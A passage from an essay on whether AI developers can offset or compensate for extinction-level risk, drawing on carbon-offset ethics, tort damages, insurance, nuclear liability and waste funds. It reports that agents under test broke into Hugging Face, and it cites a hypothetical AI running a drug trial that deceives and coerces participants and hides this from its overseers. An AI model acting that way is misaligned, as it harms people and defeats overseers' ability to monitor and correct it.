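He also thinks that carbon offsets are cheap partly because so few people buy them. If everybody offset, the cheap projects would run out, so a person should pay what offsets would cost in that world. By the same reasoning, an AI company that can hire safety researchers at ordinary salaries because its rivals have neglected safety research would have to spend more than those salaries to offset its risk.

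### Arson, bullets and a bulletproof vest

John, Askell and Wilkinson give the harshest criticism of offsetting in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*. They imagine an arsonist who burns down a house with a family of six inside, then pays for fire safety in new buildings abroad, which prevents at least as many deaths. Nobody thinks the donation makes the fire permissible. They argue that someone who flies to Thailand and pays for trees is doing the same kind of thing, because he harms some people and protects others.

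They distinguish offsetting a harm from preventing it. A man who drops a brick over a woman's foot and catches it in time has harmed nobody. If it lands and he pays her hospital bills, he has compensated her but has still wronged her. If he instead gives the money to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet, he hasn't even compensated her.

One reply is that the arsonist greatly increased his victims' risk, whereas the flyer may leave everyone's risk unchanged. John and colleagues answer with a mercenary called Carolina, who fires several bullets into the air so that they will land on a crowd of civilians half a minute later. She regrets it and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd, where someone will put it on. As far as she knows, each person's risk is now no higher than before she fired, but she has still done something terrible.

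The case is so shocking partly because Carolina meant to kill. If she had fired a flare to call an ambulance, with a small chance of hurting somebody, and then thrown in the vest, most people would probably forgive her. AI developers don't want anyone to die, so they are closer to Carolina firing the flare, but the size of the risk counts against them. Three percentage points of extinction risk is 240 million expected deaths among people now living, whereas John and colleagues put the expected deaths from a return flight between London and Bangkok at 0.0009.

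Their general argument is that a theory which allows any such offsets must either allow all of them or draw an arbitrary line. If a person can offset one wrong, it seems that he can offset another that is only slightly worse. Small steps then lead from a holiday flight to arson or mass murder. To avoid this, a theory needs a precise point at which offsetting stops working, which they find implausible. Alexander, in *Axiology, Morality, Law*, thinks that people can offset carbon emissions but not the destruction of a city with a nuclear weapon, so he accepts that there is a line somewhere.

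The argument from small steps proves less than it seems to, because similar reasoning would show that nobody can become bald by losing one hair at a time. A rule can clearly permit a flight and clearly forbid a massacre without having a precise border between them. Such a rule would also clearly forbid a 3% risk of killing everyone, unless the offset removes the danger itself.

Hill raises a related objection in *No Special Morality for Carbon Emitting*. He imagines a gun with a switch that dissolves bullets other people have fired. A man turns the switch on and shoots into a crowd to see how the gun works, saving one person for each person he kills. Hill thinks that if Barry and Cullity's theory permits boating with an extractor, it must also permit this shooting, which is absurd. In his view, the man should have turned the switch on whether or not he shot into the crowd, since doing so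 required no sacrifice, and he could have tested the gun somewhere safe.

If Hill is right, a company that has already found a way to make every AI system safer, and could publish it for free, would be obliged to publish it and couldn't count doing so as an offset. He is more lenient when a risk is small and avoiding it would require a great sacrifice, which is why he thinks his own lifetime emissions are permissible. An extinction risk of 3 percentage points isn't small, and giving up a product is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up driving, most food and perhaps one's career.

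### Killing someone and making a death more likely

Byrne offers a more generous theory in *Increasing the Risk That Someone Will Die Without Increasing the Risk That You Will Kill Them*. A gunman is about to play Russian roulette with Ben, using four bullets and an eight-chamber revolver. Annie swaps the revolver for a six-chamber one, which raises Ben's chance of death from a half to two-thirds. She then steals a bullet, which lowers it back to a half. Byrne thinks that if Ben dies, Annie hasn't wronged him, because her two actions together left his risk unchanged and the gunman killed him.

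Now Annie fires a bullet into the air herself and stops someone else from firing one. Ben's overall risk is again unchanged, but her bullet lands on him. She has wronged Ben because she killed him, and stopping the other bullet doesn't change that. Byrne concludes that people can offset an increase in someone's risk of dying, but not the risk that they themselves will kill that person.

It isn't obvious which of these an AI developer does. Byrne tentatively suggests that it depends on whether a person adds to a danger or creates it. If Annie slips a live round among the blanks in a revolver, and a man who thinks he is practising then shoots Ben with it, she has killed Ben. The first company to build a dangerous new kind of system looks more like Annie with the live round, while a company that builds one more system of a kind that others already run may be more like Annie swapping the revolvers.

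Byrne also requires the offset to come before the danger has passed. Suppose Annie steals two bullets from one gunman, who fires at Ben in the morning and misses. She can't then make a second gunman's game more dangerous in the afternoon and claim that the theft offsets the added risk. On this rule, research that made a company's AI systems safer last year doesn't offset the risk from this year's systems, unless it also makes the new ones safer.

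### Three points added and three removed

Suppose a rival's AI system carries a 5-point risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and natural pandemics carry a 4-point risk, for a total of 9. A company starts a project that adds 3 points. Its backers then pay for work that removes 3 points, which brings the total back to 9. (The figures are invented, and the risks are added together for simplicity.) That work could reduce the risk from the company's own system, from the rival's or from pandemics.

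None of the philosophers above wrote about this case. The table applies their rules to it and shows whether the work makes up for the 3 points.

| View | Own system | Rival's system | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the total matters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Barry and Cullity | Yes | No, if it stops the rival from imposing the risk | Yes, if the same people are safer |
| Berkey | Yes | Only if the backers spend what fixing their own system would cost | Probably, on the same condition |
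| Stefánsson | Yes | Rarely, because the victims would usually be different people | No, for the same reason |
| John and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Byrne | Yes, if done before the danger begins | Yes, if the company only adds to an existing danger | No, because the danger is of another kind |

Every view accepts removing the 3 points of risk that the backers themselves add, because the project then endangers nobody. This is hard in practice because the research has to work on this particular system before anyone is exposed to it.

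Making the rival's system safer is harder to classify. Cleaning up after a system that has already escaped its owner would be like taking old toxin out of the river. But most of the danger from a rival's system comes from the rival's decision to keep running it, so a company that pays the rival to stop, or gives it better safeguards, is forestalling a risk that someone else would impose. This earns the backers no credit under Barry and Cullity's theory, though it is a good thing to do.

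Berkey's rule gives a more sensible answer. Suppose the backers could remove all 3 points of risk from their own system for $2 billion, or 3 points from the rival's for $1 billion. Berkey would require them to spend the full $2 billion. If they spend half on each system, they remove 3 points from the rival's and 1.5 from their own. The total risk falls to 7.5 points, and everybody is safer than if the project had never started.

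Stefánsson mentions an exception to his own view that applies to some AI races. A man about to go for a drive sees his neighbour setting off in a similar car, on the same route and at the same speed. If he pays the neighbour to stay at home, the harm he prevents is very likely the harm he would have caused. Two companies about to release nearly identical systems to the same customers are in a similar position. If one paid the other to hold back its system, that would be forestalling, which Barry and Cullity rule out even though this kind of offset best protects the same people.

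For a person alive today, all three plans leave the risk at 9%, as long as all the catastrophes would happen at about the same time. For someone not yet born, the timing matters a great deal. If the pandemic work lowers the risk only until 2040, and the company's system is most dangerous after 2050, a child born in 2045 faces the extra 3 points of risk and gets none of the benefit, like the people on Greg's polluted river. Pandemics also threaten people unequally, since the old and those far from a hospital are more likely to die. The risk from a smaller disaster than the ones in this example would be even more unequal.

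The view that only the total matters also faces a problem, raised by John and colleagues. The backers could do the safety work without starting the project. The total would then be 6 points instead of 9, so the project still makes things 3 points worse than the best thing they could do. The offset therefore doesn't justify the project for someone who wants the best outcome.

The companies' best answer is that the project pays for the research. John and colleagues accept that the comparison changes when a person can afford to offset a harm only by causing it, as when he flies to a business meeting and earns the money for the offset there. They doubt that this is really offsetting, and would call it choosing the lesser evil. An AI company that could not fund safety research without selling dangerous systems might honestly claim the same. But the claim fails if a government, a foundation or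 the same investors would have paid for the research anyway.

### Whether research lowers the risk

Carbon emissions are easier to offset than AI risk because people can measure them. A tonne of carbon dioxide stored in a tree is roughly equivalent to a tonne emitted by an aeroplane. Nobody can measure 3 percentage points of catastrophe risk, and experts' estimates of the whole risk differ by far more than that. The company that starts the project will usually also judge how much its research has achieved.

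Some of the research would have happened without the company. If it hires 100 safety researchers, and 60 of them would have done similar work at a university, only the work of the other 40 can count as an offset. Even that overstates the offset if the company's salaries drew those 40 away from more important safety work.

Safety research can also bring a dangerous system into use sooner. A company that doesn't trust its new system may keep it in the laboratory, where it adds little risk. If a new safeguard cuts the system's risk from 3 points to 1 and the company then releases the system, the research has raised the world's risk by about a point. Similarly, if safer methods halve the risk of each release but lead the company to make three releases instead of one, the total risk rises from 3 points to about 4.5.

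Companies may still have good reason to do the research, because the systems they release may do a great deal of good, and somebody else might have released a similar one without any safeguard. But as an offset, the research should be judged by the risk people face after the company has responded to it. If the company uses a safeguard to go faster, the added risk may cancel out the safeguard's benefit.

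Much safety work is also just the care that a company already owes. A driver who fits brakes has not compensated the pedestrians. Hedberg's condition that compensation must be something not already owed excludes testing a system before release, securing it against theft and keeping the means to shut it down. Some safety work also pays for itself, since customers prefer a system that does what they ask. Work that is neither owed nor profitable could count, such as research that the company gives to its rivals at a real cost to itself, unless the cost is so small that Hill's argument about the switch applies.

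### How much safety is worth buying

One way to find where ordinary care ends is to estimate how much people would spend on safety purely for their own sake. Jones's figure of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American gives a rough answer. Removing 1 percentage point of extinction risk is worth 1% of that to such a person, or $100,000, which is two and a half years' consumption. Removing 3 points is worth at least $300,000.

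Safety research can be worth paying for even if it lowers the risk only slightly. Spending 1% of one year's consumption, or $400 per person, would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by 0.004 percentage points (1 in 25,000).

The right amount to spend depends on how quickly the research works. Let r be the remaining risk, and suppose that each $1,000 per person halves it. The next halving is worth buying as long as

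(r ÷ 2) × $10 million ≥ $1,000.

If the risk starts at 3%, the first $1,000 per person halves it, and that 1.5-point reduction is worth $150,000 to each person. The eighth halving is worth about $1,170 and the ninth only about $590, so each person should pay for eight, at a total of $8,000, which leaves a risk of about 0.012%. If each halving cost $100,000 instead, people should buy only one, which would cost two and a half years' consumption and leave a risk of 1.5%. At that price, not building the system would be much better for most people.

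This calculation leaves out future people. The present generation should spend up to $8,000 per person for its own good, so it can hardly call that spending a payment to future people. Counting them as well would justify buying further halvings, which would be for their benefit. For example, if they had as much at stake as the living, each halving would be worth twice as much, and the ninth would be worth buying too.

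A generation that spends less than it should on its own safety has therefore not begun to compensate future people. If Christiano is right that the AI industry isn't on track to make the risk acceptable, the industry is in this position.

Safety work can itself expose outsiders to risk, as when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The people there had not agreed to take part in the test. Testing is one of the main ways a company discovers that a system is dangerous, and the break-in gave researchers evidence about how such failures happen. But that evidence will offset some of the risk only if it changes how companies build and contain the next systems before anyone else is exposed to them.

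## Who pays, and how payment is secured in advance

Safety research, grain stores and early gifts to children must be paid for before a catastrophe, because no court could collect the money after an extinction and people who are not yet born cannot sue.

After a survivable disaster, people would have claims, but probably nobody could pay them in full. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if he can't pay what he owes. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion builds the system in the hundred futures, and each of the 6 survivable disasters does $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is 6% of $50 trillion, or $3 trillion. The victims can't collect more than the company is worth, so the expected payment is at most 6% of $1 trillion, or $60 billion. Even if the courts work perfectly, the owners can expect to pay at most a fiftieth of the damage from the survivable disasters, and nothing for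 the 4 extinctions. Nozick worried about people who cross boundaries without knowing whether they can pay, and here the company can be sure that it couldn't pay in full. Governments don't solve the problem either, because they too are judgment-proof against existential risks, as Trout (2024) notes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*.

Somebody has to collect the payment early and hold it for people who don't exist yet. The remaining question is who should pay.

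### Making the beneficiaries pay

The best-known answer comes from climate policy. John Broome and the economist Duncan Foley think people could control climate change without anyone in any generation making a sacrifice. *A World Climate Bank* (Broome and Foley 2016) starts from the fact that people who burn fuel ignore the damage to others, so they burn too much. Economists call this inefficient because some change, known as a Pareto improvement, would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

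They explain it with two islands. Factories on Windward Island cover Leeward Island in smog. If the Leeward Islanders can send a fee in return for cleaner air, both sides can gain. If the wind is too strong for a fee to travel upwind, the polluters would lose by cutting the smog. Future people seem to be in the same position as Leeward Islanders who can't send a fee. But if the Windward Islanders regularly float presents downwind, they can cut the smog a little and keep some of the presents, leaving both islands better off.

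The present generation also leaves later generations benefits, such as roads and cities. It could move some of that investment into insulating houses and building wind farms while consuming as much as before. Later people would inherit less capital but a cleaner atmosphere. Broome argues in *Efficiency and Future Generations* that the current mix of benefits and harms passed on to them is inefficient. Even a completely selfish generation could be paid through pensions. The young would pay the old more, then collect more from the next generation when they retired.

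Broome and Foley would use very long-term bonds. Investors who buy them have less money for conventional projects, so interest rates rise and the least profitable projects don't happen. Future people bear the cost by having fewer roads and factories. The repayment doesn't burden them as a whole, because future governments will repay future people. Broome and Foley therefore point out that this isn't literally borrowing from the future, though people often call it that.

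A government could pay for AI safety research in the same way. Suppose it borrows heavily and later people consume 3% less as a result. For someone at today's standard of living, that loss is worth about half a percent of the value of his life, by the ceiling formula. He would be better off overall if the research lowered his risk of death at the start of his life by more than about half a percentage point. If he is 3.3 times richer, the reduction only has to exceed 0.14 of a point. Because of the non-identity problem, "better off" means better for whoever is alive then.

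### The charge of extortion

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner uses the term "intergenerational extortion" for a generation's demand that future people pay it not to harm them, and he compares that generation to the mafia. If a gangster agrees to stop smashing a shopkeeper's windows for £100 a week, both may be better off than if the smashing had continued, but the shopkeeper never owed him anything. Future people are in a worse position than the shopkeeper, who can at least refuse or call the police, because the present generation would set the price and deduct it from their inheritance.

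Efficiency also doesn't determine what the price should be. If safety research costs 1 and is worth 10 to later people, the present generation could charge them 10, keep the surplus of 9, and still call the result a Pareto improvement. It could even raise the price by making the danger worse.

Broome and Foley accept much of this. They say that if you unjustly harm someone every day and your victim pays you to stop, both of you gain but "the injustice remains". They deny that present emitters have any right to compensation, and agree that the best outcome would require a sacrifice from the present generation. They defend their proposal on practical grounds, because years of failed climate negotiations convinced them that governments won't accept a sacrifice and that holding out for one would make "the best the enemy of the good". They would also give most of the present generation's gains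 to the poor and to people who have emitted little.

Other critics doubt that the plan would work as described. Arrhenius, in a reply also called *A World Climate Bank*, objects that if a much larger population inherits the same total resources, each person could be very badly off. Lawlor (2016), in *The Absurdity of Economists’ Sacrifice-free Solutions to Climate Change*, challenges the plan's assumptions and thinks the argument for it could harm both present and future people.

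I think the practical defence is a good reason to borrow for safety research if the alternative is no research. But it is weaker for AI than for the climate, because AI endangers the people who would borrow. By the earlier estimate, they should each spend thousands of dollars on safety for their own sake, and borrowing that money would make their descendants pay for a previous generation's protection. Borrowing is easier to defend for any further research that only concern for later people would justify. Even then, a government could first charge the companies that create the risk.

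Broome and Foley would also pay the owners of oil and coal to leave them in the ground, but only what the reserves are really worth. That is less than the market price, because burning all the reserves would ruin the economy that the revenue comes from. An AI company that wanted payment for holding back a dangerous system should expect a similar reduction if investors have valued its shares on the assumption that it can sell such systems safely.

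Debt-financed research may be sensible, but it doesn't compensate future people for the risk of an AI catastrophe. Even if the research makes them safer, they would have to repay the debt that funded it.

### Damages for near misses

Courts usually award compensatory damages, which cover the harm to the people who sue, and can add punitive damages for malice or recklessness. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that after a smaller accident, courts use punitive damages to make AI companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe, while the companies can still pay.

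Weil (2024) gives an example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. An AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into participating and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million in compensatory damages. The jury also decides that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is split among the participants, so each gets a further $20 million.

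Charging a company for the risk after a near miss, while the courts still work, is practical for a trillion-dollar disaster, but for extinction the sums soon become too large for any company to pay. If we value each of the eight billion people now living at $10 million, a 0.2% risk of extinction has an expected cost of $160 trillion, which is more than the world produces in a year. A company that could pay $200 billion could cover a risk of only about one in 400,000. Counting future people would raise the cost further.

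The proposal also needs changes to American law. Courts require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award a high multiple of the compensatory damages. Here the multiple would be 200. Trout adds that the awards may be unconstitutional, that juries' estimates of the risk would vary widely, and that companies might find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety measures. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk needs such estimates, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen a particular system fail. This seems fair, although one failure in a drug trial is weak evidence about whether the risk was 0.2% or 0.02%.

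A more serious problem is that a dangerous system may give no warning. Companies that expect no near misses have no punitive damages to expect. They might also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the large danger. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal, Weil replies that courts should give heavy weight to how closely the small and large harms are linked, so that a company pays punitive damages only if the best precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the large one.

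In the drug trial, all the money goes to the 100 participants, so future people benefit only if the prospect of paying makes companies more careful. Weil's original article also discusses a law that would divert part of punitive damages into an AI safety fund. A quarter of the $2 billion would give the fund $500 million for research that might protect people who could never have sued.

*The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) describes further gaps, including that companies can move to countries with weaker rules and that many governments are immune from such claims. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) warns that strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was careful, could make insurance so expensive that it hurts the people the rule should protect. In February, Weil was still presenting his framework as a proposal at Harvard (2026).

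### Insurance and the nuclear cap

Weil would also require AI companies to buy liability insurance, with coverage that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their systems. A company that couldn't persuade an insurer to cover a system, or its investors to set aside enough money, couldn't release it. The insurer would be judging the danger with its own money at stake. But insurers can be judgment-proof as well, and a policy that pays out up to $5 billion gives the insurer no reason to care whether a disaster costs $50 billion or $50 trillion.

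Nuclear power has dealt with this problem by capping what companies owe. Under the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor owners carry all the liability to the public and give up most of their legal defences after a severe accident. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the money comes in layers:

- **Private insurance.** Each site buys $500 million of cover.
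- **The other reactors.** If that runs out, each of the 95 reactors in the scheme pays up to $158 million, plus a possible 5% surcharge. This brings the total to about $16.3 billion.
- **Congress.** Beyond that, the industry owes nothing more, and Congress decides whether to pay. The Act doesn't say where the money would come from.

Insurance for American nuclear plants is cheap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025. The largest payout so far was about $71 million, for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Insurers had cash ready for families there by the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and young children leave. Fukushima caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, while the liability limit for a similar American accident involving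 three reactors would be $47.8 billion.

Most of the $16.3 billion is collected only after an accident. The owners pay the second layer at no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so the full amount would take nearly seven years to arrive. Like the pool of 100 households, this works only if most members are unharmed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so a pool of AI companies would be small and a single disaster could ruin all of its members.

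Weil and Trout disagree about whether AI developers' liability should be capped. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, wants developers to carry limited liability with compulsory insurance, on the nuclear model, because insurers would study the risks and press for safer designs. Weil objects that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes. He says the nuclear model makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. Compensation matters a great deal to survivors, and for them a guaranteed $16 billion is better than an unlimited claim against a bankrupt company. Compensation does nothing for people who would die, so for them I side with Weil.

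Trout and colleagues would combine several sources of money. AI companies would insure each other through a mutual (a non-profit insurer that its customers own), and the government would cover losses above a limit. Investors could also buy catastrophe bonds, paying in money at the start and losing it if the disaster happens. Only the bonds put the full sum aside in advance, which makes them expensive, and they supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in the market growing, but even he expects cover only in the billions by 2030, a small fraction of the losses from a disaster costing trillions. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies.

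Under Trout's other proposal, developers would pay the government a fee before each large training run, based on a survey of experts' estimates of the risk. The survey's scoring method would reward answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted, which should encourage honesty. A developer's answers wouldn't affect its own fee, so it would gain nothing by understating the risk.

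The fees would then top up the companies' own contributions to safety research. Under the formula he recommends, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of what each contributor gave. If one company gives $100 million, the project gets $100 million. If four give $25 million each, it gets (5 + 5 + 5 + 5)², or $400 million, and the government supplies the other $300 million. This rewards research that many companies find useful. This scheme is the only one of these in which the payment comes before any accident and reaches people who would otherwise die, though as a lower risk and not as money.

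### Two funds for nuclear waste

Nuclear waste will be dangerous for many thousands of years, so governments have had to collect money in advance to protect people who don't exist yet. A 1982 US law made the federal government responsible for burying the waste and made the waste's producers pay. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund Summary as of December 31, 2025* lists a one-time fee for electricity generated before April 7, 1983, and a continuing fee on electricity sold after that. The continuing fee was a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour.

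The government succeeded in collecting the money but still has nowhere to put the waste. By the end of the 2025 fiscal year, the Nuclear Waste Fund had taken in $62.9 billion and spent $11.5 billion, leaving about $51.4 billion, according to Department of Energy accounts. A year earlier, the difference was $49.5 billion (Department of Energy, 2024). Congress considered several sites and in 1987 chose only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Unlocking U.S. Nuclear Growth Requires a Waste Strategy* reports that Nevada's politicians have fought the choice ever since. The project took most of the $7.5 billion spent on a first repository, and the department still requests money to guard and maintain the empty site. After a court ruling, the fee fell to zero in 2014. Taxpayers have meanwhile paid reactor owners more than $10 billion in damages because the government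 never collected their waste.

Another weakness of the fund is that it consists mostly of US government bonds, so the government has borrowed the money from itself and spent the cash on other things. When someone builds a repository, Congress will have to approve the spending and taxpayers at the time will have to redeem the bonds. Unless the government used the cash to build something lasting or to borrow less from others, the people the fund was supposed to spare will still pay.

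Sweden has done better. Its reactor owners pay a fee per kilowatt-hour into a fund that a separate public agency manages, and the government regularly revises the fee as cost estimates change. The owners must also provide guarantees in case a reactor closes early or the work costs more than expected. The fund can hold shares and other companies' bonds as well as government debt. The industry's waste company chose a site at Forsmark, where the local council agreed to take the waste. The government approved the site in 2022, and construction began in 2025.

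Sweden had a willing town and engineers who could estimate the cost of a tunnel in granite. An AI safety fund would have neither a site nor a design, so nobody could work out the right fee in the same way. It could still copy the separate agency, the guarantees and the regular revision. Neither country's fund is really compensation, though, because the money pays for a precaution the industry already owed, and none of it would go to someone made ill by the waste in the year 3000.

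### What developers and governments had promised by late 2026

The largest pledge has come from the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. In October 2025 it promised an initial $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society against the risks of AI, or about $3 for each person now alive. Anthropic's founders have said they will give away 80% of their wealth.

Others have proposed public wealth funds, which would own shares in AI companies or in the wider economy and pay the public from the returns. In 2021, Altman suggested taking 2.5% of the value of large companies each year in shares and distributing money and shares to every adult. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a fund that would give every American citizen a stake in the growth from AI. How much such a fund would leave for later generations depends on how much it pays out. The guideline for Norway's oil fund is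 that the government should spend only the expected real return, about 3% a year, so that the capital lasts. AI shares might also be worthless to survivors of a disaster, like the company shares in the earlier comparison with a food store.

A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't require an independent audit or set aside money for victims. A European directive extends product liability to software, including AI, for products sold from December 2026. Claims under it generally lapse ten years after a product goes on the market, or twenty-five if the injury is slow to appear. Someone born in 2060 therefore couldn't claim for a system released in 2027 unless the developer had substantially changed it in the meantime.

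| Promise or law | Who benefits | Are future people named? | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion | Patients, and anyone the safety work protects | Only as part of "all of humanity" | The sum doesn't, but charity law ties the foundation's assets to its purpose |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | Whichever causes the founders choose | No | No |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | American citizens at the time of each payment | No | No, it is a proposal |
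| California's law | The public, through greater openness | No | Yes |
| European product liability | Injured people who sue in time | No | Yes |

Weil's damages, Trout's fees and the mutual for AI companies would do more, but they are still proposals.

The trust is an old legal arrangement that can name future people as beneficiaries. A grandfather can leave money to grandchildren who haven't been born, and the trustees must look after it for them. If living relatives want to change the terms, a court can appoint someone to represent the unborn grandchildren. English law generally lets a private trust last for 125 years and a charitable one last indefinitely. If an AI company signed a contract in 2027 to pay a fixed sum into such a trust every year and later stopped, the trustees could sue it for the benefit of a child who would be born in 2090.
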